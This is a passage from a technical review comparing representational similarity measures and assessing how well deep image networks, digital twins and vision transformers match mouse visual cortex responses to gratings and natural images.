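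In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image networks in pairs. Each measure produced a table of similarities, and these tables correlated with one another at 0.75 on average. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks best. Its *d*′, the gap between within-group and between-group similarity in units of their spread, averaged 3.70, against 0.87 for regression and 0.53 for CCA. Procrustes also correlated best with similarity in the networks' behaviour, meaning their choices and errors when classifying objects, at 0.70, followed by CKA at 0.64, RSA at 0.52, regression at 0.26 and CCA at 0.19.

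The behaviour in this test came from linear readouts fitted to each network, and Harvey and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect CKA and Procrustes to track those readouts. That result can't fully explain the ranking, since CCA also measures agreement between readouts and came last. Regression scores barely distinguished trained networks from untrained ones, because trained networks predicted the activity of untrained ones well.

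Wu and colleagues tested how well each score could group 35 networks by design and training method, and found a similar order. RSA and CKA did best, with *d*′ of 3.95 and 3.91, followed by soft matching (3.59), which pairs individual units as close to one-to-one as the unit counts allow. Procrustes reached 2.96 and regression 2.09. The scores followed the same general trend when used to tell visual areas apart across people in human brain scans. On this evidence, scores that can transform one system more freely to fit another are worse at telling systems apart.

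Thobani and colleagues dispute that a stricter mapping is always better. They trained copies of one network from different random starts and tested whether each method could match a layer with its counterpart in another copy while keeping other layers apart. Soft matching did worse than regression because it often failed to match a layer with its counterpart. Plain regression also fell short, because responses in two copies were close to linearly related before each unit applied its final nonlinear step, but much less so afterwards. They also tested a mapping that undoes this step, applies linear weights and then reapplies the step. It predicted the responses better than plain regression and separated the layers better than RSA. They knew the exact nonlinear step in these simulated networks, but have to approximate it for real neurons.

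The choice among geometry-based scores may matter less than is often thought. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between CKA and RSA results across parcels of cortex. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied RSA, CKA and Procrustes to 27 representations, including music-trained networks and simple spectral features, and found that the three scores ranked them similarly. Much of that agreement came from the wide gap between trained models and controls, so it is less helpful for choosing between two good models. The ranking also depended on settings within a single score, such as the distance used in RSA or the number of dimensions kept for Procrustes.

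The number of stimuli also limits how finely models can be ranked. With five conditions, RSA has only ten distances to rank, so the correlation can take only certain values, about 0.012 apart. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, four models had the same correlation. With 120 gratings, the steps are far too small to matter, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the recordings and the choice of stimuli. However, none of these tests shows that agreement among scores means that two systems work the same way. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports cases where RSA, CKA and Procrustes all fail to detect the same difference.

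## How closely do deep networks match mouse visual cortex?

Deep networks trained on visual tasks match mouse visual cortex moderately well. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) found a network whose predictions had a noise-corrected correlation of about 0.41 with neurons' responses to photographs. That was 90% of the score they got by predicting one mouse's neurons from those of other mice. But a correlation of 0.41 corresponds to only about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

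Earlier studies disagreed about whether training a network improves its match to mouse visual cortex, how deep the network should be, and whether the order of its layers corresponds to the order of the mouse's visual areas. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the studies' methods. More recently, researchers have made the most accurate predictions by fitting networks directly to the recordings, but this approach addresses a different question from the earlier studies.

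### Measuring mouse areas against VGG16

VGG16 is an image network with 16 layers of trained weights. It is usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019) compared each mouse area with every layer of VGG16 and called the best-matching layer the area's "pseudo-depth". They used calcium responses, pooled across animals, to the Allen Institute's 118 natural photographs, but not the responses to gratings.

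Shi and colleagues scored similarity in two ways. One was a form of RSA based on correlations between activity patterns. The other, SVCCA, reduces each system to its 40 strongest directions and then applies canonical correlation analysis. With only 118 photographs, SVCCA gives substantial scores even to unrelated responses. Once centred, the responses can vary in only 117 directions, so two unrelated sets of 40 directions have squared correlations that average 40/117, or 0.34. The researchers plotted a baseline with shuffled responses, which shows how much of each score is due to chance.

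All six areas matched the middle layers of VGG16 best. V1 matched somewhat earlier layers than the other areas, and the higher areas had no clear order, which the researchers took as a sign of parallel organisation. AM and RL had the lowest similarity to any layer. RL's similarity may have been low because the microscope's field of view had crossed the border into somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Nayebi and colleagues later excluded RL from the same imaging data for this reason.

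Shi and colleagues also tested whether 118 images and a few thousand neurons were enough for a reliable comparison. They compared VGG16 with itself, using random photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet. With about 120 images, they could identify the correct layer, whichever photographs they drew. They then kept only a random sample of units in one copy. About 1,000 units were enough to identify the correct layer, and about 2,000 brought the score close to its value with all units.

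This test was easy because the units had no noise, the sample was random, and the network contained an exact match. None of these conditions holds for a mouse. The test also used only photographs, so it doesn't show that 120 gratings, which differ in just three quantities, would identify a layer equally well.

Image size could also affect the results, because the layer that matches an area might simply be the one with receptive fields of the right size. The main analysis used 64 × 64 pixel images to approximate the mouse's blurry vision. The areas still matched middle layers at 32 and 128 pixels, although larger images moved the SVCCA match to deeper layers. V1 may match earlier layers partly because its receptive fields are smaller.

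### Trained and untrained networks

Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *How Well Do Deep Neural Networks Trained on Object Recognition*, used a network trained on ImageNet to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in V1, LM, AL and RL to natural images. It did better than classical models built from a few filters, but the same network with random weights did equally well. The layers that best predicted each area gave no evidence of a hierarchy among the areas. Earlier work in monkeys had found both a benefit from training on objects and a hierarchy. Cadena and colleagues suggested that recognising objects in still pictures might be the wrong training task for modelling mouse vision.

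Conwell, Mayo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, tested the same idea on many more networks. They used 91 network designs, each in a trained and an untrained version, along with 22 networks trained without labels and a set trained on 24 different visual tasks. From the Allen imaging survey they kept only excitatory neurons whose peak responses did not depend significantly on running and whose responses in two halves of the trials correlated at 0.8 or more. That left 6,619 of about 59,600 neurons. The stimuli were again the 118 photographs.

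On average, training helped under both scores. With RSA, every trained network scored higher than its untrained version. With ridge regression, however, 17 of the 91 designs, including VGG16 and AlexNet (an older eight-layer network), predicted neurons' responses as well or better without training.

The networks also matched the neural data better than simple filters did. A bank of Gabor filters, which respond to small patches of stripes much as many V1 neurons do, scored 0.07 in regression and 0.20 in RSA. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, scored 0.18 and 0.42. The best RSA score for any network in any area was 0.54, in AL, where the reliability of the neural data was 0.89.

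### Building in the mouse's anatomy

Shi, Tripp and colleagues (2022) designed MouseNet around the mouse's wiring. Signals go from a model geniculate to a model V1, then through five parallel branches that represent LM, AL, RL and two other lateral areas, and finally to the postrhinal area. Each cortical area has three stages, one each for layers 4, 2/3 and 5. The researchers used cell counts to set the number of filters in each stage, and data on real connections to set how far and how densely the model's connections spread. They left out feedback. MouseNet has about 87,000 convolutional weights, while VGG16 has 14.7 million.

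Under RSA, MouseNet and VGG16 were about equally similar to the mouse's V1, LM and AL, even though MouseNet classified only 37% of ImageNet photographs correctly at 64 × 64 pixels and VGG16 classified 60%. Each network's similarity to cortex also tended to peak early or midway through training, while its accuracy kept rising. Shi, Tripp and colleagues concluded, as Cadena and colleagues had, that classifying photographs is probably not the right training task for models of mouse visual cortex.

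The model's areas didn't correspond neatly to the real ones either. The real LM resembled the stages of the model's V1 more than those of the model's LM. A likely reason is that the mouse's areas resemble one another far more than any of them resembles the network.

Anatomy did seem to help with individual units, although it had given MouseNet no advantage in the population score. The researchers used the static gratings to compute how selective each neuron and network unit was for orientation. After training, the spread of selectivity across MouseNet's units was closer to the mouse's than VGG16's was.

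### Smaller pictures and no labels

Nayebi and colleagues began by measuring how well one mouse's neural responses predict another's. They used partial least squares, a regression that first compresses the predictors into a few combinations (here 25), because it gave the highest agreement between animals of the mappings they tried. They fitted it on 59 of the 118 photographs, tested it on the other 59, and corrected for noise in both the predictor and the target. They then used the same method to predict the neurons' responses from each network layer. Their main results come from 1,731 sorted units in the Neuropixels recordings, and they used the imaging data as a check.

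These are some of their scores, as noise-corrected correlations in per cent:

| Network | Training | Image width (pixels) | Electrodes | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | labels | 224 | 26.0 | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | labels | 64 | 33.2 | 27.1 |
| VGG16 | contrastive | 64 | 37.8 | 28.7 |
| AlexNet | labels | 64 | 37.3 | 30.3 |
| AlexNet | contrastive | 64 | 41.3 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-101 | labels | 64 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
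| ResNet-101 | contrastive | 64 | 39.9 | 31.6 |
| MouseNet | labels | 64 | 31.1 | 25.9 |
| MouseNet | contrastive | 64 | 36.0 | 30.1 |
| Four layers, six streams | none | 64 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

Contrastive training uses no category labels. The network receives altered copies of each photograph and learns to produce similar outputs for copies of the same photograph and different outputs for copies of different photographs. All the contrastive networks in the table use a version called instance recognition.

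The first row shows the network that earlier mouse studies borrowed from work on monkeys. It reached 56% of the agreement between animals, and the contrastive AlexNet reached 90%. The gap between them is about 15 points. Shrinking the images accounts for 7 points, training without labels for about 4.6, and replacing VGG16 with AlexNet for the last 3.6. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the changes, but image size accounts for a large part of the improvement in any order. The 64-pixel image size is based on mouse vision. A mouse can resolve at most about half a cycle per degree, which takes one pixel per degree, and its V1 covers some 60 to 90 degrees of the visual field.

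The case for shallow networks is weaker than the case for small images. On the electrode data, AlexNet scores 1.4 points higher than the 101-layer ResNet when both are trained contrastively and about a point lower when both are trained with labels. The two tie on the imaging data. Depth therefore neither helps nor hurts much. MouseNet, despite its realistic wiring, scores below AlexNet under both kinds of training.

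A network's accuracy at classifying objects did not track how well it predicted mouse neurons. The VGG16 with 224-pixel images was the best classifier in the study, at 72% correct, but the worst predictor of the neurons. Nayebi and colleagues argue that contrastive training suits the mouse because it produces a general-purpose representation of the visual world. To support this, they used the first layers of two AlexNets as the fixed visual system of a simulated rodent, which then learned to collect rewards in a maze. Its average reward was 297 with the contrastive network and 262 with the label-trained one. However, networks trained on views from inside the maze predicted real neurons less well than networks trained on ImageNet. This fits the argument less well, since a maze is presumably closer to a mouse's life than photographs of household objects are. The researchers attribute this result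 to the maze's unrealistic images.

### Why the studies disagree

Cadena and colleagues' finding that training makes no difference depended on which network they used and how they scored it. According to Conwell and colleagues, the network was VGG16, and they also found no benefit from training when they tested it with regression. Similarly, in Nayebi and colleagues' scores, a label-trained VGG16 at 64 pixels did about as well as small untrained networks, which reached 33 to 34%. Other networks do benefit from training. For example, contrastive training raised the score of a four-layer network with two streams from 33.6% to 40.2%.

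Regression favors untrained networks more than RSA does. An untrained convolutional layer applies many random filters across the whole image, and regression can rely on the few useful ones, while RSA counts them all. Bo and colleagues had found the same contrast between regression and other scores when they compared image networks with one another. Conwell and colleagues found that, in regression, training made the biggest difference to transformers and similar designs, which are not built around local filters that repeat across the image.

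Object categories may also matter little in mouse V1. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, trained two networks, one that takes images as input and one that takes V1 activity as input, to give matching outputs for each picture. The networks identified the right photograph out of 280 from neural activity alone in 37% of cases. They relied mainly on coarse, low-level structure rather than on what the picture showed.

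Conwell and colleagues and Nayebi and colleagues disagree less than they seem to about the effect of training with labels. In regression, Conwell and colleagues found that a contrastive ResNet-50 and a label-trained one scored about the same, at 0.182 and 0.184. Nayebi and colleagues report a gap of under two points for the same architecture, and their larger gaps are for AlexNet and VGG16. Conwell and colleagues caution that they made only one such comparison, and that a firm answer would require training several copies of each network.

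"Depth" means two different things in these papers. Shi and colleagues (in 2019) and Conwell and colleagues report where in a network the best-matching layer lies, while Nayebi and colleagues report how many layers a network needs. The results are compatible. Conwell and colleagues found the best match about a third of the way in, which in VGG16 is about the fifth layer, and the best model in Nayebi and colleagues' 2023 study is the first four layers of AlexNet. Extra layers don't lower a network's score, because each study keeps only the network's best layer for each area. Deep networks therefore have more chances at a high score, which may explain some of the weak positive correlation between depth and score (about 0.2) in Conwell and colleagues' survey.

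The Mouse vs. AI competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, had one track for how robustly an artificial agent forages by sight and another for how well its network predicts the activity of mouse neurons. Pham and Dao (2026) won both tracks and describe their entries in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*. Their robustness entry was a two-layer network, while their neural prediction entry had 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million weights. They credit greater depth and capacity for the better neural prediction. This suggests that shallow networks are not always the best match for the mouse, but it doesn't overturn the 2023 result, because the task, images and neural data all differ from those of the earlier studies.

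The evidence for a hierarchy is thin in every study. Conwell and colleagues found a statistically significant but tiny tendency for areas higher in the anatomical order to match deeper layers. Kendall's *W*, which would be 1 if all networks ranked the areas identically and 0 if they did not agree at all, was 0.04 for regression and 0.06 for RSA. A survey of so many networks can detect a very small trend, but it compared every network with the same neurons, so the test doesn't show that the trend would recur in other mice. Cadena and colleagues compared one network with four areas and found no hierarchy. Nayebi and colleagues report that contrastive training improves the match to the mouse's hierarchy. These results are consistent with a real but slight ordering, in which V1 is distinct from the higher areas and those areas are hard to tell apart.

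The headline percentages differ mostly because the studies use different denominators. Conwell and colleagues found that their networks scored 0.73 below the neurons' own reliability but only 0.10 below predictions from other mice. With reliabilities near 0.9, these figures imply scores of about 0.17 for a typical network and about 0.27 for other mice. The network therefore reached roughly 63% of the agreement between mice, which lies between the 56% and the 90% in the 2023 study.

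Nayebi and colleagues found that agreement between animals rises with the number of recorded neurons, and they extrapolated that it would approach 1. A network's score doesn't depend on how many neurons the other mice contribute. Recording more neurons per mouse would therefore raise the ceiling and lower the same network's share of it from the current 90%.

### Networks fitted to the recordings

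*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* (2024) sorts models of this kind into two groups. Task-driven models take their features from a network trained for another purpose, as in nearly all the studies above. Data-driven models learn everything from pairs of stimuli and recorded responses. They usually have a shared core of layers and a small readout for each neuron, and training fits both to the recorded responses. Since thousands of neurons share the core, data from each neuron improve the features available to the rest.

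Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, fitted a deep network to recordings from many mice. The network also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli it had not been trained on.

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger dataset of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice, recorded in 323 sessions. The model can take any combination of video, the animal's behaviour and the activity of other neurons as input. On the main tracks of Sensorium, a public competition in predicting mouse visual responses, it scored 0.37 on the 2022 data, compared with 0.33 for the competition winner, and 0.33 on the 2023 data, compared with 0.29 for the winner.

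Performance kept improving as the researchers added sessions, but hardly improved once the model had more than 80 million parameters. Willeke and colleagues conclude that the models are still limited by a shortage of data. Nayebi and colleagues, using much smaller recordings, had concluded that more stimuli might distinguish candidate models better than more neurons would. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) shows that much larger stimulus sets are possible. Its six mice each saw between 32,000 and 53,000 natural images, hundreds of times as many as the 118 in the Allen surveys. The paper's model has only four convolutional layers before its readout.

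A score of 0.33 in Sensorium can't be compared directly with the contrastive AlexNet's 0.41, because Sensorium correlates predictions with single trials and doesn't correct for noise. If a neuron's responses to two showings of the same video correlate at 0.15, even a perfect model of how the video drives the neuron would correlate with a single trial at only √0.15, or 0.39. A score of 0.33 would then be 85% of the maximum.

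Extra inputs can raise a model's score above that maximum because they carry information about the animal's state during that trial. The 80-million-parameter version of OmniMouse scored 0.25 when it predicted a second of activity from the preceding second alone, 0.34 when it also had the video, and 0.37 when it had the video and the simultaneous activity of 256 other neurons. An image network that receives only the picture cannot predict this part of the response.

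### What fitting to neurons can and can't explain

The contrastive AlexNet learned its features without any neural data, and the recordings were used only in the final regression. If it predicts neurons better than a label-trained AlexNet, that is some evidence about *why* the cortex responds as it does, because the two networks differ in their training objective. A network fitted to neurons provides no such evidence, because it is trained to match the cortex's responses whatever their cause.

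A fitted network can also stand in for the animal, predicting responses to millions of images that no experimenter would have time to show. It gives a practical estimate of how much of the response can be predicted from the stimulus. A task-driven network that scores well below a fitted one, on the same neurons and the same measure, is missing something that could have been learned from the images.

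A fitted network that makes good predictions doesn't necessarily resemble the mouse's visual system internally. *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) examines whether the encoder, recurrent and readout parts of the 2025 foundation model have counterparts in that system.

Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* that networks can predict neural activity almost equally well and still differ in what they represent. They fitted eight networks to V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. The networks had the same training data and objective and differed only in the layers that process the image. Two of them predicted held-out activity with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but a linear readout trained to distinguish eight grating orientations was 78% accurate with the first network and 61% accurate with the second. Across all eight, networks that predicted neural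 activity better tended to support better orientation readouts (a correlation of 0.79), so the prediction score was an informative but incomplete guide to what a given network represented.

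## Do gratings and natural images give the same picture?

Gratings and natural images give only partly the same picture. A mouse neuron's responses to gratings give some indication of how strongly it fires to photographs on average, but they poorly predict which photographs will drive it or whether any will drive it reliably. Similarly, a model's units can have V1-like orientation tuning while its population as a whole behaves differently from V1's. A similarity score computed from the 120 Allen gratings may therefore not hold for the 118 photographs, even with the same neurons and the same network.

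### What each kind of stimulus covers

Full-screen gratings give the experimenter control, and they also reach every neuron's receptive field wherever it lies on the screen, as Dyballa, Field and colleagues point out in *Encoding manifolds constructed from grating responses organize responses to natural scenes*, a 2024 preprint. The grid of gratings covers the relevant orientations and spatial frequencies, so a neuron's strongest response to it is probably close to the strongest that any grating could evoke. A photograph has different content in every part of the screen, so a neuron may not respond only because its receptive field fell on a patch of sky.

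The main objection to gratings is that they are a tiny part of what an animal sees. *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus* (2025) notes that even a screen of 10 × 10 pixels with 10 grey levels can show 10¹⁰⁰ different images.

The 120 Allen gratings span at most 60 independent directions in the space of possible images, which has 4,096 dimensions for images of 64 × 64 pixels. Shifting a grating by half a cycle swaps light and dark, so the gratings at phases 0.5 and 0.75 are the negatives of those at 0 and 0.25. These negatives provide no new information about a neuron that simply adds up weighted pixels. The 118 photographs are a small sample too, spanning at most 118 directions.

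Researchers long accepted the narrow range of gratings because they assumed that responses to gratings capture the key features of a neuron's behaviour and that departures from them are minor. de Vries (2020) describes this assumption in *A Large-scale Standardized Physiological Pipeline Reveals Functional Organization* and notes that these responses have turned out to lack strong predictive power.

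### What the recordings show

The Allen imaging survey tested this assumption by measuring how reliably each neuron responded to each type of stimulus, then grouping neurons with similar patterns of reliability. One large class responded reliably to none of the stimuli, and most of the other classes responded reliably to some types but not others. A neuron's response to gratings therefore does little to predict whether it will respond to photographs or movies. Some neurons may have seemed unresponsive because of the choice of stimuli, since a neuron that responded to none of the 118 photographs might have responded to a different one.

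Even a small change to a grating can make responses hard to predict. *Model-based analysis of pattern motion processing in mouse primary visual cortex* (2015) compared responses to four drifting gratings with responses to four plaids, each made of two gratings overlaid at right angles. The researchers imaged 4,088 neurons in anaesthetised mice and analysed the 877 that responded selectively. Some neurons that responded similarly to the gratings responded very differently to the plaids, and vice versa. If V1 neurons simply added up their inputs, their responses to the gratings would have determined their responses to the plaids.

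The type of stimulus also changes how neurons fire together. *Stimulus type shapes the topology of cellular functional networks* (Tang, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2024) uses Allen Neuropixels recordings from seven mice, covering six visual areas and six types of stimulus. The researchers drew a "functional connection" from one neuron to another when spikes in the first were followed, after a short delay, by unusually many or few spikes in the second. Such a connection shows coordinated firing and need not correspond to a synapse.

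Static and drifting gratings produced denser networks than photographs and movies. Full-screen flashes produced about as few connections as a grey screen. Neither differences in firing rate nor running accounted for these results. Tang and colleagues counted how often each possible pattern of connection among three neurons occurred. The same patterns were unusually common for every type of stimulus, but the neurons that took part in them differed between stimuli. Strongly interacting groups of neurons were more likely to lie within a single area when the stimulus was more complex.

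However, the networks for static gratings and natural stimuli both had a large share of connections within areas. Tang and colleagues built each network from all the trials of one stimulus type, so the connections reflect both neurons responding to the same images and neurons fluctuating together when the image stays the same.

### Building an encoding manifold from gratings

Dyballa and colleagues found a closer link between the two kinds of stimulus by using an encoding manifold, here a map that places neurons according to how they respond to gratings over time. They built the map from the Allen Neuropixels data.

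1. They arranged the responses in a three-way table of neurons, stimuli and time. Drifting and static gratings have trials of different lengths, so each kind had its own table. In the static table, the stimulus axis had the five spatial frequencies, and the time axis strung together the responses to different orientations at the neuron's best phase.
2. They approximated each table as a sum of a few simple components:

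$$T_{ist} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, a_{ir}\, b_{sr}\, c_{tr}.$$

Here *T* is the response of neuron *i* to stimulus *s* at time *t*. Component *r* has a time course *c*, a set of stimuli *b* that evoke it, and a weight *a* for how strongly each neuron shows it. The factor λ sets the component's overall size. None of these numbers can be negative, because firing rates can't be negative.

3. They let the responses shift around the circle of orientations while fitting the components. Two sharply tuned neurons therefore count as similar even if one prefers 30° and the other 120°.
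4. They used each neuron's weights as its coordinates and linked it to its neighbours, with an algorithm that adapts the size of the neighbourhood to the local spacing of the points.
5. They applied a method called diffusion maps to the linked points. It places two neurons close together when many short chains of links join them.

The map included only neurons that responded significantly to at least one drifting grating. Describing it took five or six dimensions, though the published figures show two at a time. In V1 and the five higher areas, neurons were spread continuously across the map, from sharply tuned to broadly tuned. The same researchers had earlier found separate clusters in the retina, each matching a known cell type.

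Dyballa and colleagues built their map without the photographs and used them only to colour the finished map. For each neuron, they divided the mean firing rate to the 118 photographs by the mean rate to the 120 static gratings and took the natural logarithm. This log ratio varied smoothly across the map in all six areas. In V1 it varied roughly at right angles to orientation selectivity, so both sharply and broadly tuned neurons included some that preferred photographs and some that preferred gratings. In the higher areas, neurons that preferred gratings tended to be more selective for orientation and to fire less.

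The preference also depended on cortical layer. In V1, the mean log ratio was +0.29 in layer 2/3, or about 34% faster firing to photographs than to gratings. In layer 6 it was −0.21, or about 19% slower. Layer 6 also favoured gratings in the higher areas, though not significantly in RL. An experiment that uses only gratings will therefore drive some layers relatively harder than others, and imaging in layer 2/3 samples neurons that gratings drive comparatively weakly.

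In every area, neurons that preferred the lowest or highest spatial frequency in the grid (0.02 or 0.32 cycles per degree) tended to fire more to photographs, while those that preferred the middle frequencies tended to fire more to gratings. Dyballa and colleagues suggest that coarse detail shows where an object is and fine detail shows what it is made of. The pattern could also come from the grid's limited range. Suppose a neuron responds half as strongly one step from its preferred frequency and not at all beyond that. If it prefers 0.08, it responds to three of the five frequencies, with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, for a mean of 0.4. If it prefers 0.02, one neighbour lies outside the grid and the mean is only 0.3. With the same response to photographs, the second neuron's log ratio is therefore 0.29 higher. Comparing each neuron's best grating with its best photograph would largely avoid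 this problem.

### How these findings fit together

The encoding manifold organises neurons by how much they prefer photographs on average, not by which photographs they prefer. Suppose two neurons respond identically to every grating, with a mean of 4 spikes per second. When shown four photographs, the first fires at 12, 0, 4 and 0 spikes per second, and the second at 0, 4, 0 and 12. Both average 4, so they have the same position on the map and a log ratio of zero, but their responses to the photographs have a correlation of −0.67.

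The studies also include different neurons. The imaging survey classified neurons whether or not they responded to gratings, whereas the encoding manifold excludes neurons that respond to photographs but not to drifting gratings. Such neurons are strong evidence that responses to different types of stimulus are separate. Tang and colleagues examined a different property, the coordination of spikes between neurons, which can change while every neuron's average rate stays the same.

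The evidence for a smooth gradient also comes mostly from looking at a coloured map. Such a map can show that neurons with similar ratios lie near each other, but it doesn't measure how accurately a neuron's position predicts its ratio. A stronger test would be to hold out some neurons' responses to photographs, predict them from neighbours on the map, and report the error.

### Gratings as a test of models trained on natural images

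Researchers also use gratings to examine models trained on photographs or video. These models typically weren't trained on gratings, so any V1-like tuning in them comes from natural images or from the neural responses to those images.

Three studies from 2026 took this approach. Lima and colleagues tested their eight networks fitted to V1 activity in freely moving mice, a type of model often called a "digital twin". *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues) examined the large network of mouse visual cortex that Wang, Fahey and colleagues published in 2025. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues) tested vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information among all the patches from the first layer. It used no mouse recordings.

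| Study | Gratings | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | 16 orientations × 16 phases × 8 spatial frequencies, full screen | tuning of 108 units in each network |
| Bertram and colleagues | drifting gratings and moving dots or lines, 11 patterns × 8 directions | encoding manifolds, similarity to recorded V1 |
| Mohan and colleagues | 36 orientations × 4 phases × 5 spatial frequencies, fading towards the edges | how far orientation organises each layer, tuning of single units |

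### Tuning inside the digital twins

All but one of the measures that Lima and colleagues used to describe tuning came from their 2,048 gratings at full contrast. They tested contrast separately, at eight levels. To measure orientation selectivity, they used an index based on the whole tuning curve:

$$\mathrm{gOSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r(\theta_k)\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r(\theta_k)}.$$

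The index is 0 when a unit responds equally to all orientations and 1 when it responds to only one. The units had an average index of 0.30 and preferred spatial frequencies of about 0.08 cycles per degree. Lima and colleagues describe both values as broadly compatible with mouse V1.

Network units can have negative values, so Lima and colleagues subtracted the minimum from each tuning curve before calculating the selectivity index. This makes a weakly tuned unit look more selective. For a curve of 10 + 2 cos 2θ, the index is 0.1 without the subtraction and 0.5 with it. The index can be compared between units and neurons only if the researchers treated the neurons' curves in the same way.

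The networks resembled V1 less closely when analysed as whole populations. Lima and colleagues recorded each network's internal activity during 5,000 natural video clips and split it into independent directions of variation, ordered from strongest to weakest. If the variance in direction *k* falls off as *k* to the power −α, a larger α means that the first few directions account for more of the variance. Earlier recordings of mouse V1 responses to natural images gave an α close to 1, and the networks' values were higher. Networks that predicted neurons better tended to have a lower α (a correlation of −0.81). This analysis used units from a later part of the network than the tuning analysis did, so the two results describe different populations.

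### Encoding manifolds of a foundation model

The foundation model has a series of convolutional layers, called the encoder, followed by a recurrent stage that carries information from one video frame to the next. A readout stage then converts this activity into predictions for individual neurons. Bertram and colleagues sampled 2,000 units from each chosen layer, built encoding manifolds from their responses, and compared these with manifolds from recorded retina and V1 neurons.

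They also scored each stage's similarity to V1 with four measures, including RSA and regression. The mean score was 0.21 to 0.32 in the encoder, 0.53 in the recurrent stage, 0.38 in the readout and 0.48 for the final predictions. RSA alone gave 0.46 for the recurrent stage and 0.41 for the final predictions, but at most 0.10 for any encoder layer.

The recurrent stage had the best scores, but in its manifold the units still grouped by shared filter instead of forming a smooth sheet like V1's. The readout units split into separate clusters, nearly every one made up of units from a single filter. Only the final predictions formed a continuous sheet like V1's, but many of these predicted neurons gave brief bursts of activity that Bertram and colleagues did not find in the recordings.

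Part of the encoder's unusual structure came from padding, the border of blank values that convolutional networks usually add around an image. Units near the border responded strongly to everything and formed an arm on the encoding manifold that has no counterpart in the retina. The arm disappeared when Bertram and colleagues sampled only central units. An analyst who shows full-screen gratings to a network and keeps units from every position could run into the same problem.

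### Do models fitted to natural video predict responses to gratings?

The foundation model appears to capture tuning better than timing. It can predict responses to kinds of stimuli it was not trained on. Bertram and colleagues found that its predicted neurons had similar distributions of orientation and direction selectivity whether the stimuli were moving noise or gratings and flowing patterns. But the time courses of the predicted responses didn't match those in V1.

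That mismatch is not a direct measure of error, because the recorded V1 neurons came from different mice from those used to train the model, and the original experiments placed the screen at different distances. To compensate, Bertram and colleagues scaled the stimuli by 0.7, which they chose because it made the stimuli easiest to tell apart across the network's layers. Lima and colleagues tested whether a readout could recover a grating's orientation from their networks, not whether the networks predict a neuron's response to it.

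The most direct test would fit a model to a neuron's responses to natural video, then compare its predictions for gratings with the same neuron's recorded responses. Similar tests are possible with the data in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), which describes scans lasting about 84 minutes. The same neurons were shown 64 minutes of clips from films, sports videos and a virtual environment, as well as simpler artificial videos. A model that does well on such a test may still fail when fitted to gratings and tested on natural video, because natural video contains edges at many orientations, while gratings contain none of its textures, corners or objects.

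### Orientation in vision transformers

Mohan and colleagues used a form of RSA to measure how strongly orientation organises the responses of a whole layer. They calculated how different the layer's responses were for every pair of their 720 gratings, then correlated these differences with the angles between the gratings' orientations. A high correlation means gratings with similar orientations evoke similar activity, whatever their phase and spatial frequency.

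In most of the networks, the score rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Where it fell depended on the training method, which made more difference than the network's size. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels by matching their outputs for different views of an image, kept a high score until about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which is trained to predict an image piece by piece, the score collapsed after about 10%. In MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches, it was still rising at the last layer.

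Individual units in the transformers had tuning widths of 15° to 40°, measured from the peak of the curve to half its height. Mohan and colleagues call this range V1-like, but the study they cite for comparison recorded from macaques, so the match doesn't show that the transformers resemble mouse V1.

They attribute the falling score in deeper layers to a shift from simple features to the meaning of images. Gratings alone can't establish this, because the score also falls if a layer becomes more sensitive to spatial frequency. Two gratings with the same orientation but different frequencies then evoke different activity. The grid's range of frequencies is also limited, since its finest gratings have only about five or six cycles across the image. If the image represents the full 120° of the Allen screen, the grid covers only the two lowest Allen frequencies.

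The grating scores were somewhat related to performance on photographs. Mohan and colleagues added simple readouts to six frozen networks and tested them on nine tasks, such as classifying images and estimating depth. On a pooled scale from 0 to 1, DINOv3 scored 0.92, DINOv2 0.63 and AIMv2 0.23. MAE scored only 0.36 despite its strong orientation score at the last layer, so a higher grating score did not always mean better performance. The layer where the orientation score peaked closely matched the best layer from which to start retraining in all six networks tested for this.

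### From similar tuning to a similar population code

If two populations have identical tuning curves, neuron for neuron, their average responses to the stimuli used to measure those curves must also match. Researchers usually have weaker evidence, such as similar distributions of selectivity or tuning width, and populations that are similar in these ways can still have very different population codes.

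Two hypothetical populations, P and Q, each have six neurons and are tested with the six Allen orientations. Every neuron responds as 1 + cos 2(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is its preferred orientation, so all twelve have the same gOSI, 0.5. The preferences in P are spread evenly over the six orientations, while every neuron in Q prefers 0°. P therefore responds with a different pattern to each orientation, but Q responds identically to 30° and 150°, and to 60° and 120°. The CKA between them is √½, or 0.71. An encoding manifold built as above would not separate P's neurons from Q's, because it is designed to ignore preferred orientation.

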